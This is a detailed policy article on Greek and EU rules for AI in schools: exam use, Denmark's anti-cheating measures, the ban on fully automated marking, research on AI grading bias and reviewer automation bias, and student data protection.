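Individual teachers can't change the rules for some other exams. In the second year of the vocational lykeio, students sit written promotion exams that draw on a national bank of graded questions, under a ministerial decision on the 2025–26 school year in the Εφημερίδα της Κυβερνήσεως (the Government Gazette). A separate decision of March 2026, also published there, arranges national diagnostic tests in Greek and maths for the last year of gymnasio. If a teacher let her class use a chatbot in the diagnostic tests, its results couldn't be compared with those of other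 schools. The new decision probably doesn't let teachers do this, though the ministries' summary doesn't address the point.

The Panhellenic exams for university places have their own rules. A central committee sets the questions, candidates write by hand in exam centres, and the ministry's yearly instructions forbid them to bring in mobile phones or other electronic devices. Class teachers have no say in these conditions. The device ban already rules out using a chatbot, whether or not the AI decision formally extends to these exams.

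The new rule also adds little to most ordinary tests, because the phone ban already applies and would also cover a smartwatch or camera glasses. A student who photographs a question under the desk has broken that ban even if they never use AI. The new rule matters mainly where students are allowed to use a screen, such as in a test in the computer room or one that a student with a disability writes on a laptop. It also matters in distance lessons, where the ban relies largely on trust.

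### What controlled use could look like

The ministries don't explain in their summary what "controlled" means. At a minimum, the teacher would have to decide before the test which tool students may use, in which part of the test and for what purpose. Vaguer limits would be hard to tell apart from simply allowing AI.

Students can't use their phones, so the first practical problem is equipment. According to the phone rules that the Υπουργείο Παιδείας, Θρησκευμάτων και Αθλητισμού (the education ministry) quoted to parliament, teachers may use their own electronic equipment as well as the school's, but only for teaching and within the rules on safety and personal data. A teacher could therefore project a chatbot from her own laptop, type in a question the class has agreed on, and have students assess the answer on paper. She could also print an AI-written answer beforehand, such as an account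 of the fall of Constantinople with four mistakes, and give marks for finding and correcting them. Students would not need an account or a device for either exercise.

In a more ambitious Danish trial, some upper secondary schools could let students use AI in the English exam from 2026, but only in the oral part (AFP, *Danish students to be allowed to use AI for English exams*, 2025). Students receive a topic and have an hour to prepare with any available tool, including AI, before the examination begins. STUK (2025), the Danish agency for education and quality, said the trial aimed to find exam formats that let digital tools support learning and also make cheating harder. The two-step format meets both aims fairly well, because students can use AI to prepare what to say but have to hold the conversation themselves.

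Danish schools have also considered a "product exam", where students make something over time and then present it orally. Danske Gymnasier cited the ministry's summer 2025 trial of this format in marketing, a subject in the business branch of upper secondary school. VIVE, a Danish social research centre, then evaluated the marketing exam and two trial exams in maths. Among other things, it examined whether the exams suited the aims of the subject and supported learning while students prepared for them.

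Greek teachers who want to copy any of these methods may find that they conflict with the Greek rules. The use of AI is voluntary and must not affect students' marks, but in a test with a chatbot, students who use it well will presumably get better marks than those who refuse. A method complies with both rules only if a student can decline to use AI and still have a fair chance at full marks. The printed answer with mistakes easily meets this condition, since everybody works from the same sheet. An hour of free preparation with AI is harder to justify, unless students who decline get an equally useful set of books and notes.

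### The case for oral and supervised work

If neither software nor teachers can reliably tell who wrote an essay, schools can make authorship matter less by having students write in class or explain at school what they wrote at home. Teachers then mark something they have seen students do, without having to accuse anyone.

According to Omnibus' *Artificial intelligence forces several degree programmes at Aarhus University to change exams*, programmes at the Danish university have in many cases replaced take-home assignments with on-site or oral exams. STUK reported good experience with pen-and-paper tests in languages that students take up as beginners, and saw signs that students learned more and mastered the language better.

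Oral exams have weaknesses of their own. Davidsen and Paulsen (2026), two researchers at Aalborg University, point out in *Fair og synlig bedømmelse* ("Fair and visible assessment") that students find oral exams subjective and opaque, and seldom know what counted or why they got their grade. A second marker can review an oral exam afterwards only if it was recorded, which in a Greek school would mean storing a minor's voice. Shy students and those still learning Greek may know far more than they can say in ten minutes.

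An oral defence tests whether a student understands the essay, which is slightly different from whether he wrote it. A clever student could have a chatbot write the essay, study it for an evening and answer every question. That would be fine if the assignment was meant to teach him about photosynthesis, but not if it was meant to teach him to write, which only writing under supervision would do.

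For Greek teachers, the obvious objection is time. A literature teacher with four classes of 25 would need 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, to spend ten minutes with each student on one essay. Greek secondary teachers teach roughly 18 to 23 hours a week, so one round of conversations would use up most of a week's lessons, and the other 24 students in each class would need something to do. She could instead question three students per class each week and get through everyone in about nine weeks. This might deter copying almost as well, since nobody would know whose turn was next.

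Supervised writing also takes lesson time, and it could make school more like exam preparation. OLME, the federation of secondary teachers' unions, has opposed both the national question bank and the diagnostic tests for that reason, though its objection wasn't about AI. The lykeio already revolves around the Panhellenic exams, and the long essay or research project at home is one of the few tasks that don't resemble an exam. If teachers give it up because of AI, students lose practice in finding sources, changing their minds and revising, none of which fits into 45 minutes.

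### Denmark's emergency measures

Denmark decided to move in the same direction in August 2026. The new education minister, Magnus Heunicke, had announced an emergency package at the end of June, a month after the government took office. The students who graduated that summer were the first to have had AI throughout upper secondary school, according to *Regeringen vil bremse AI-brug i gymnasiet med strakspakke* (2026) ("The government wants to curb AI use in upper secondary school with an emergency package"), an agency report in the Danish tabloid B.T. Twenty-five teachers had told the newspaper Berlingske that AI had markedly weakened students' skills, and another newspaper, Politiken, had found a worrying drop in written exam grades in spot checks.

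This evidence is only suggestive, because the same students had spent part of lower secondary school at home during the pandemic, which could also explain the drop in grades. Heunicke didn't wait for the results of a trial of AI with 10,000 students, due in the autumn, because he said things had to move faster. He thought schools couldn't keep setting homework and trusting students to do it at home.

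On 6 August the ministry announced three measures:

- **An oral defence of major written assignments done at home.** This one is compulsory and took effect immediately.
- **Monitoring of students' screens during exams.** The ministry also wants schools to use a firewall that limits what students can open, both in exams and in lessons.
- **More written work at school under controlled conditions.** The ministry encourages this and leaves it to schools.

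Reports differ on how much of this is binding and for whom. B.T.'s *Gymnasieelevers skærme skal overvåges i kamp mod AI-snyd* (2026) states in its headline that students' screens are to be monitored. Orie's CNN report, *Danish high schoolers will have to verbally defend written assignments*, makes the weaker claim that the ministry is calling on schools to use such tools. Orie also writes that the oral defence applies to all exams written at home, while the Danish report mentions only the SSO, the major written assignment in a two-year programme called hf. About 9,000 students a year write one, a figure also given in TechRepublic's *Denmark Adds Oral Defenses to Curb AI Cheating in High Schools*. The two descriptions probably mean much the same thing, because the comparable project in the ordinary three-year gymnasium already ends in an oral exam. Denmark has in effect extended an existing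 practice to the programme that lacked it, a smaller change than most international headlines suggested.

Organisations of school leaders, teachers and students all welcomed the measures and asked for more lasting ones. Anders Frikke, who chairs the upper secondary teachers' union, told the ministry that students should have to declare AI use in major assignments and prepare for oral exams without AI. The English trial allows AI during that preparation. Oscar Tønsberg Hoffmann, chair of the students' association DGS, warned against moving written work from home to school without making it better for learning. A week later the association complained that there were still no clear guidelines on AI and invited the minister to a meeting, as B.T.'s *Gymnasieelever ser gråzoner ved AI og inviterer minister til møde* (2026) ("Upper secondary students see grey areas in AI and invite minister to meeting")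 reports.

Anne Fløe, head of education at the employers' organisation Dansk Industri, objected that schools can't pretend the technology isn't there. The organisation wants a separate subject on understanding technology. Heunicke conceded in June that the changes would cost money for examiners and other exam expenses, but did not yet know how much.

Greece needs less of this package than Denmark does. Danish students write many of their exams on laptops, so cheating happens on screen and schools look for it there. Greek students mostly write theirs by hand with a teacher in the room, and the university entrance exams have never included an essay written at home. If a Greek school monitored screens with AI, it would be using a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

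The oral defence is the part Greek schools could use, since the rule on assignments sets a limit but gives them no way to check it. Denmark can pay examiners to question 9,000 students about one large piece of work each. A Greek teacher would have to question students alone, about ordinary homework, so she would have to save it for the one or two assignments a year that count most.

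## Human oversight and the ban on fully automated assessment

A Greek teacher may not leave the marking of a test entirely to an AI system. The ministries' Greek summary lists the "fully automated assessment of students or teachers" among the practices that the decision expressly forbids. Assessment is fully automated when an AI system assesses a student or teacher and no person makes the decision. In AI-assisted marking, the system suggests a mark or points out mistakes, and the teacher decides the mark.

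### May AI take part in marking at all?

Proto Thema and Cedefop both describe the ban as covering "fully" automated assessment. Carassava's version omits "fully", which would extend the ban to assisted marking. That is stricter than the ban's wording supports, because "fully" would be unnecessary if AI could play no part in assessment.

Another line in the summary gives the stricter version some support. The ministries write that the use of AI "does not affect assessment", which could mean either that students neither gain nor lose marks by choosing to use AI, or that nothing an AI system produces may influence a mark. Fotopoulou, a researcher on AI governance, seems to take it in the second sense. She writes in *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom?* that the Greek state has clarified that AI will not apply to student assessment.

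The first meaning is more likely. The same line also protects students' standing at school and teachers' standing as employees, so it appears to be about what happens to people who use AI or decline to. On that reading, AI-assisted marking is lawful in principle, but the rules on personal data restrict it tightly. A teacher would have to remove anything that identifies the student before pasting in an essay, and she couldn't upload her mark book. Until the ministry clarifies the rule, a cautious teacher has good reason not to use AI-suggested marks for anything that counts towards a term grade.

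### Four cases

Suppose a history teacher removes the names from 25 essays on the causes of the First World War, pastes them into a chatbot with her marking scheme, and copies the marks into her mark book without reading the essays. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that an organisation can't avoid the law by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must look at the relevant information. By that standard, the marks are fully automated because the teacher didn't read the essays, even though she formally set every mark.

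If a teacher reads five of 25 essays marked by AI, finds the marks sensible and confirms the other 20 without reading the essays, she has checked the system but hasn't assessed those 20 students.

The Greek rules on AI systems presumably don't cover a self-marking multiple-choice quiz. The program compares each answer with a key that the teacher wrote, so the teacher has already judged which answers are right. The EU's AI Act doesn't count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people have defined. But if the quiz asks for two sentences on why salt melts ice, and a language model decides whether they are correct, an AI system is judging the student, so the teacher needs to read the answers.

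It is less clear whether the ban covers AI feedback without a mark. A chatbot might tell a student that her second paragraph makes a claim without evidence. The Greek word for assessment, *axiologisi*, is broad enough to include this, but the student can ignore the comment and nobody records it, so it looks more like support for learning. The judgement is more serious if the program also chooses her next exercises. If it sets a student's level too low, she could spend weeks on easy fractions without a teacher having decided that she should. A teacher who can see and change the level would prevent this.

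The ban also protects teachers. For example, software might rank a school's maths teachers by how much their students' marks improved. Using that ranking as the evaluation would break the rule. If the head teacher writes the evaluation but knows little more than the ranking, the case resembles that of the unread essays. The separate ban on profiling would probably stop such software anyway.

The school district in Houston, Texas, evaluated teachers partly with scores from a private company's secret formula. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' lawsuit to go ahead because the teachers had no way to check whether their scores were right. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. A Greek head teacher would face the same difficulty, since nobody can properly review a number without knowing how the software calculated it.

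### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

EU law has restricted decisions made solely by computer since a 1995 directive, whether or not they involve AI. Article 22 of the GDPR, which replaced that directive in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, adds that such decisions should not concern children.

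Whether the GDPR restricts automated marking depends largely on whether the mark significantly affects the student. The 2018 guidelines give university admission as an example of a decision with a significant effect. A mark that makes a student repeat a year probably has one too, but a routine vocabulary test doesn't. Under the GDPR alone, a school could therefore let software mark vocabulary tests without human review. The Greek ban, as the ministries summarise it, is stricter. It applies however minor the mark is and has none of the GDPR's exceptions, so a school couldn't avoid it by getting consent from students or parents.

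The EU's Court of Justice has also made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a human pass on a machine's result. In December 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the banks made the decisions, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, an AI-suggested mark could count as an automated decision if the teacher nearly always accepts it. The analogy is weaker if she has read the essay, because she can then check the suggestion against her own reading.

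### What the AI Act requires in education

The AI Act lists four educational uses of AI as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or which one they attend
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a student learns next
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- monitoring students for cheating during tests.

A program that chooses a student's next exercises could therefore be high-risk even if it never gives a mark. Greece's state tutoring service, which plans personalised learning with its EduAI system, may have to consider this. The Act separately lists systems that evaluate workers, so software that ranks teachers would also be high-risk.

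Systems on the list are exempt from the stricter duties if they have little influence on the decision and don't profile people. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks a teacher's finished marks and flags those that depart from her usual pattern. The exemption therefore favours using AI to check a teacher's marks over using it to produce them.

Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a school could not comply by simply telling an untrained junior teacher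 to approve the results.

The Act's ban on inferring emotions in schools covers systems that work from faces, voices or other bodily data. In its 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, the European Commission gives software that infers students' interest and attention as an example of what schools may not use. Eye-tracking in an online exam is allowed if it records only where a student looks, but the high-risk rules on monitoring tests would then apply. A program that guesses a student's mood from her typed answers seems to fall outside the EU ban, because text isn't bodily data, but the Greek ban on processing personality or behaviour would probably cover it.

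Greek teachers could easily misread the exception to the ban on emotion inference. eTwinning (2026), a draft guide for Greek schools in the EU's programme of online joint projects, describes a ban on both emotion inference and social scoring in schools, "except for medical or safety reasons". In the EU AI Act, that exception applies only to emotion inference.

### The delay until December 2027

The same draft guide gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. This was correct in June, when eTwinning put the guide out for consultation, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, changed the date a month later. The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an overview by the law firm Cooley, it came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties had been due to start.

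They will now apply to education from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The ban on emotion inference did not change. The package also prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, dates these prohibitions to 2 December 2026. They strengthen the rule against deepfakes in Greek schools.

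Some marking software may avoid the high-risk duties for longer than 16 months. As adopted, the Act exempts systems already in use on the start date unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The omnibus kept a grace period of this kind and clarified who benefits. If the Greek state bought a marking system in autumn 2027, its developer might therefore have almost three more years to comply.

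Fotopoulou reports that educators' unions across Europe criticised the package for the delay and for removing the duty to ensure that people who work with AI understand it. She calls the delay a "danger zone" for countries like Greece, where OpenAI is introducing its product in schools in the meantime. She also describes Greece as "seemingly exempt" from the formal checks on high-risk systems, because the state has ruled out AI in assessment. But any exemption would last only as long as nobody used the product for marking.

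The rules are harder to apply to general chatbots, because companies don't sell them as marking software. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, also from a law firm, the European Commission has drafted guidance on such multi-purpose systems. Under the draft, developers would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts, or take on the high-risk duties. If a company excluded marking and a school used the chatbot for it anyway, the school might take on the developer's responsibilities, because the Act treats anyone who changes a system's purpose in this way as its provider. The school would then need technical documentation that no Greek gymnasio could produce.

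Until December 2027, the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions with serious effects, and the AI Act covers emotion inference. Neither covers most everyday marking, including vocabulary tests that the teacher doesn't read and suggested marks that a teacher confirms after a glance. The Greek ban is the only rule that specifically requires a human decision in these cases. It also lacks the support that Article 14 would provide. The ministries list human oversight mechanisms among their safeguards and can insist on them when the state buys a system, but they can't make a foreign company redesign a free chatbot that a teacher opens at home.

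### Does a human reviewer make AI marking safe?

The Greek rule and the EU's rules both rest on the assumption that having a human in charge makes a real difference. The argument for marking is that an AI system's marks mostly match a competent teacher's, so few need correcting, and that the teacher can recognise the wrong ones and will overrule them. It also assumes that reviewing takes less time than marking from scratch, since otherwise she would have no reason to use the system. If all of this is true, students get their work back sooner and their marks are no worse.

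#### How close AI marks come

The German study *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to a Greek gymnasio. It compared five language models with 37 teachers on 20 essays by students in years 7 and 8, who are about 12 to 14. The best model, OpenAI's o1, ranked the essays much as the teachers did, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 means an identical order. The models were best at judging language and tended to grade too generously, particularly on content.

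An AI can rank essays in a similar order to teachers and still give different grades. In *Grading exams using large language models*, Flodén (2025) had ChatGPT mark 463 answers from three master's-level exams in Sweden. Its total scores fell within 10% of the teachers' in 70% of cases. But it gave the same final grade in only 30% of cases and a neighbouring grade in another 45%, because a few points can move a student across a grade boundary.

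Flodén used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and even o1 is well behind the models of late 2026. AI and teachers' grades probably agree more closely today, but they can't agree perfectly because teachers don't agree with each other. In 2018 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, estimated that candidates in mathematics had a 96% chance of receiving the grade that senior examiners would have given them, but candidates in combined English language and literature had only a 52% chance. So when an AI system gives an essay 14 out of 20 and a teacher would have given it 16, the system isn't necessarily wrong.

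This strengthens the case for AI marking but weakens the case for relying on a human reviewer. She can see when a correct mathematics solution got no credit, but almost any essay mark within two or three points of her own will look reasonable, especially if the chatbot has added a fluent paragraph to justify it.

#### Bias that a reviewer can't see

In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) of the American testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o mark about 13,000 essays by American secondary students on a six-point scale. It gave on average 0.9 points less than human markers, and the gap was 1.1 points for Asian American students. The models in the German study were too generous, so a teacher can't correct AI marks by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

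Removing names, as the Greek rules require, doesn't solve the problem of bias in AI marking. For *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?* (2025), Yang, Raković, Gašević and colleagues tested GPT-4o on more than 25,000 essays. The model could often tell from the text alone whether English was the writer's first language. When it correctly identified a student as a non-native writer, its marking errors were larger. A student who learned Greek at ten might face similar errors, though the study tested only English.

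AI feedback can be biased even when it doesn't include a mark. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave language models the same 600 essays with different descriptions of the student. The models praised students more when the description called them Black, and commented more on grammar when it called them Hispanic or English learners.

A conscientious teacher could read every essay and still miss all of this, because she sees one essay and one mark at a time, and a difference of 0.2 points between groups appears only in the average of hundreds. Finding it would require comparing marks by students' background, and schools can't enter that information into an AI system.

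#### How often reviewers defer

The clearest figures on deference come from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give experts wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

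Training in AI doesn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, but for half of them the advice contained errors in three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors with sound advice.

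Teachers may behave differently from doctors because they know their students and the stakes are lower. But the lower stakes could also make them less careful, especially when they have many essays to return in a few days.

Suppose an AI system gives 10 clearly wrong marks in 100, and a teacher corrects 46% of them, the proportion of cases that the best radiologists got right despite a wrong suggestion. Five or six wrong marks remain. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many she would give marking alone. If she would give eight, the students are better off with the system, even though she misses more than half of its mistakes. If she would give three, they are worse off despite her oversight.

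A more accurate marking system makes fewer errors, but the reviewer is more likely to miss each one that remains. If only 2 marks in 100 are wrong, she may check two classes' work and find only one error, and most people would start to skim.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Adding a teacher to an AI system therefore doesn't necessarily improve the marks.

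#### The time it takes

Time savings are the weakest part of the argument for AI-suggested marks. If a teacher needs five minutes to read an essay and one to decide on a mark, 25 essays take her two and a half hours. If AI suggests the marks and she still reads every essay in full, she saves only the 25 minutes of deciding. To save more, she has to read less, which brings her closer to the fully automated assessment that the rule forbids.

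*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and makes a broader objection. Green argues that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect, and that the policies let governments adopt flawed systems while the blame falls on the employees who oversee them. In Greek schools, those employees would be the teachers, who would have to explain bad marks to angry parents.

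A teacher can reduce the risk by marking first and consulting the AI system afterwards. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own view before seeing the AI's output were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore protects a teacher's independence, but she will also reject some good corrections. She could sensibly reread only the essays where her mark and the system's differ by more than two points out of 20. This saves her no time, but it might make her marks fairer.

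Besides accuracy, another reason to have teachers decide grades is that students can challenge them. A student who gets 13 can ask her teacher why, point to a paragraph the teacher misread, and perhaps have the grade raised to 14. That opportunity would be worth keeping even if an AI system marked more consistently than any teacher. It depends on the teacher having read the essay.

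## Personal data: what may not be entered into an AI system

A teacher who wants an AI system's opinion on an essay has to decide what to paste in, even if she will read the essay and choose the mark herself. In the English version of the ministries' summary carried by Proto Thema, six kinds of information have to stay out:

- full names
- photographs
- voice samples
- grades
- health data
- any other information that could identify a student or teacher.

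The last item covers any other personal data, such as an address, a student number or the fact that someone captains the school's volleyball team. The ministries also forbid anyone to create profiles of students or teachers, or to process data on their personality or behaviour. Teachers have the same protection as students, so a student may not upload a photograph of her maths teacher to generate a caricature.

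Carassava describes a looser rule, under which schools may not enter names, voices and grades "without rigorous anonymization". The qualification makes little sense for names, since anonymising data removes them, but it could reasonably apply to grades, since "One student got 14 and another got 17" identifies nobody. The summary ends its list with "any *other* information" that could identify someone, which suggests that the ministers excluded grades because they can identify a student. But the ministers listed grades without any exception, and a teacher who only wants the class average can use a spreadsheet.

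### When a person is identifiable

Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if anyone could work out who they are by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. The GDPR does not apply to data that are anonymous, meaning that nobody could identify the person in this way.

Pseudonymisation is weaker than anonymisation because it can be reversed. If a teacher replaces the name on an essay with "student 17" and keeps a list of the numbers and names, anyone who finds the list can identify the student. The GDPR therefore still treats pseudonymised data as personal data. Using a code reduces the harm if the essay leaks, but the school keeps all its data protection duties.

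The EU's Court of Justice applied this to exams in 2017, in the case of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had asked to see an exam paper he had failed. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, whether or not the examiner knew whose paper it was. In 2025 it qualified this in a case about an EU banking authority that had sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, without the key to the codes. The court held that such data stay personal for whoever holds the key, but not necessarily for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone.

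An essay without a name may still be personal data for the school, even if an AI company can't tell who wrote it. The ministries don't specify in their summary who would have to be able to identify the student, so a cautious teacher would consider whether someone who knows the school could.

The summary also seems contradictory. The ministries list "anonymization or pseudonymization" as a safeguard, but there should be nothing to pseudonymise if no identifying data may be entered. Most likely, the list of prohibited data covers what people type or upload, while the safeguard also covers what a system holds about its users, such as accounts and past conversations.

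### An essay with a mark of 14

For example, a teacher might want ideas for feedback on a student's essay about whether young people should leave their home towns, and start typing into an AI system: "This is by Eleni Markou, second year of lykeio on our island. She has dyslexia and I gave her 14 out of 20. What should she work on?" The teacher would have to remove almost all of this before submitting it.

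| In the draft | Problem | What the teacher can write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Eleni Markou | Full name | Nothing; she also checks the page header and the file name |
| Second year of lykeio on our island | Could identify her | "A lykeio student" |
| She has dyslexia | Health data | "Comment on the argument and ignore the spelling" |
| I gave her 14 | Grade | The criteria for a good essay |
| "My mother's pharmacy", in the essay itself | Identifies her family | "A family shop", or she leaves the paragraph out |

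Dyslexia counts as health data because the GDPR's concept of health includes disability. eTwinning's draft guide for Greek schools also lists learning difficulties, along with health and family circumstances, as sensitive information that teachers should not share. The teacher can still get the feedback she needs by telling the AI system to ignore spelling, without mentioning a diagnosis, and she can adapt the feedback to Eleni afterwards.

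The island is harder to deal with. The same guide gives "a pupil in the sixth year" as an example of a safe description, which it is in a large town but may not be on a small island. Roughly 100,000 students in Greece are in each year of secondary school. If one in 20 has dyslexia, "a second-year student with dyslexia" fits about 5,000 people nationally and four or five in an Athens school with 90 students in the year. In an island school with eight students in the year, it probably fits one at most. Anyone who learns the island from the essay, or from the school's name on the account, can then identify her.

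Eleni might also write that the ferry didn't come for six days in February and that her mother ran out of insulin to sell. If the island has only one pharmacy, removing Eleni's name does little to hide who she is. Language models are good at using such clues. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2023) asked several models to infer where Reddit users lived, what they earned and other personal details from their comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and models could still infer personal details after the comments had been run through an anonymisation tool.

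On a small island, the teacher would do better not to paste in the whole essay. She could enter one paragraph without personal details, or describe the difficulty in her own words: "How do I help a student who lists arguments but doesn't connect them?" This is data minimisation, the GDPR principle of using only the data a task requires. It protects Eleni better than deleting details from the full essay, though the AI's advice will be more general.

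Students can also reveal personal data about themselves. A 14-year-old who asks a chatbot for help with a poem may add that his parents are separating, and the teacher may not see the message until he has sent it.

### Signing in without giving a name

Registering for an ordinary chatbot usually requires an email address and often a name, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against entering names. Access through the Panhellenic School Network could avoid this problem. The ministries promise secure authentication (a reliable check that users are who they claim to be) and strict limits on access.

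Students can log in to an AI system without the AI company learning who they are. The network can check a student's password, send the company only a random code, and keep the record of which code belongs to which student. The company would see that user 7F3K asked about osmosis, but only the network could identify 7F3K as Eleni. Italy seems to have chosen something similar, since La Tecnica della Scuola's *Intelligenza artificiale a scuola, via libera del Garante Privacy* ("AI at school, green light from the privacy authority") reports that the authority approved AI in schools with pseudonymised access.

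A student who signs in this way isn't anonymous. The school needs to be able to identify her if, for example, she uses the system to write threats to a classmate. But if her code stays the same for three years, it links three years of questions, which may identify her even without the key. The network could protect students better by issuing a new code every term and a different one for each company, but a tutoring program would then lose everything it had recorded about a student each time the code changed.

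It is also unclear how much the ministries want logged. Proto Thema's English text has "logging of all processing procedures", which sounds like a record of every conversation. The phrase in the ministries' Greek summary, *katagrafi olon ton diadikasion epexergasias*, could equally mean the register that the GDPR already requires of most organisations. That register describes which data an organisation handles, why, and for how long, but does not include students' questions.

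A full log of conversations would help a teacher supervise and a school investigate abuse. It would also record what hundreds of teenagers asked, at what hour and in what mood, which is close to the behavioural data that the ministers don't want anyone to process. A log of times, accounts and tools would be enough for most investigations. If the network did keep the conversations, it would need to delete them after a few weeks and let very few people read them.

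The ministries also require international information security standards, without naming any in the summary. The best known is ISO/IEC 27001, under which an organisation identifies the risks to its information, adopts measures against them and has an outside auditor check that it has done so. A certificate is good evidence that a company guards its data carefully, but not that the company should have the data.

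### Does a tutor that adapts build a profile?

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, for example to predict their performance or behaviour. It permits profiling under certain conditions and restricts some decisions based on it. The Greek ban on profiling, as the ministries summarise it, is stricter because it has no exceptions.

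This is a problem for software that adapts to each student. Many such programs use a method called knowledge tracing, which keeps a running estimate of the chance that a student has mastered a skill. Say the program puts Eleni's chance of having mastered fractions at 40%. It assumes that a student who has mastered them answers correctly 90% of the time, and that one who hasn't still guesses correctly 20% of the time. If she gets the next exercise right, the estimate becomes:

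0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

If she gets it wrong, the estimate falls to about 8%. In the full method, the program then raises the estimate slightly, because she may have learned something from the exercise. The program moves on to a new skill once the estimate is high enough, often at 95%.

That number is an automated evaluation of Eleni's performance, so it fits the GDPR's definition of profiling even if the program has only a code for her. On a strict reading, the ban therefore rules out most adaptive tutors. On a narrower reading, the ministers meant to stop profiles of the person, such as "gives up easily" or "likely to drop out", and a record of which exercises she can do is no worse than a teacher's notebook. The narrower reading is sensible, and the government's own plan for personalised learning with EduAI would be hard to carry out under the strict one. But the ministries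 mention personality and behaviour separately, so the ban on profiles ought to cover something more.

A program can adapt to a student in some ways without keeping a lasting record. For example, it can give a hint after two wrong answers and delete the answers when the student closes it. The eTwinning guide describes personalised learning in much this way, with one student asking for another example and a classmate for a different explanation. It adds that good teaching with AI doesn't depend on collecting students' personal data. But a program that keeps no record has to find the student's level again every time, and five minutes of test questions would take up a ninth of a 45-minute lesson.

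#### The case for a strict ban

A school can't take back data once a company has stored them, and the eTwinning guide warns that many AI tools store what people enter or use it to improve the system. Large collections of data also attract thieves. In 2024 an American college student broke into PowerSchool, which makes software for managing school records, and obtained data on more than 60 million students, according to US prosecutors. PowerSchool's records weren't AI profiles, but the theft of profiles showing which students struggle, give up or have a diagnosis would be worse than the theft of addresses.

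CNIL's *AI and Education* presents a resolution in which the Global Privacy Assembly, which brings together data protection authorities from around the world, calls the use of personal data in schools particularly sensitive. CNIL, the French authority, leads the assembly's working group on digital education. A simple rule is also more practical, because a teacher with 25 students waiting can follow "no names, no marks, no health data" but can't be expected to weigh necessity and proportionality before each prompt.

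#### What it would cost students

How much students lose depends on how well adaptive tutors work. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (Pane et al., 2014), probably the largest trial, randomly assigned 147 American schools to either an algebra course with adaptive software or their usual course. It found no gain in the first year. In the second, high school students gained about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The middle school result was too uncertain to count as a gain.

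That is a useful improvement, but the course also came with its own textbook and teaching methods, so the trial doesn't show how much the stored record contributed. The tutor in the Turkish experiment used hints written for each exercise to avoid the harm done by the plain chatbot, and such hints don't in themselves require a record of the student. A strict ban on profiles would probably mean students learn somewhat less mathematics, though the loss would be smaller than a company selling adaptive software would claim.

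The ban on voice samples could do more damage. A student who can barely write because of a disability may depend on dictation software, which needs his voice. Software for practising English pronunciation needs the student's voice too. Read strictly, the rule takes these tools away from the students who gain most from them, even if the software runs entirely on the school's own computer and sends nothing out.

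The ministry could solve both problems with two narrow exceptions. One would cover assistive software that deletes the recording immediately. The other would allow coded records of which exercises a student has mastered, kept no longer than the school year. Until then, schools that buy an adaptive tutor risk breaking the rules if the narrower reading is wrong.

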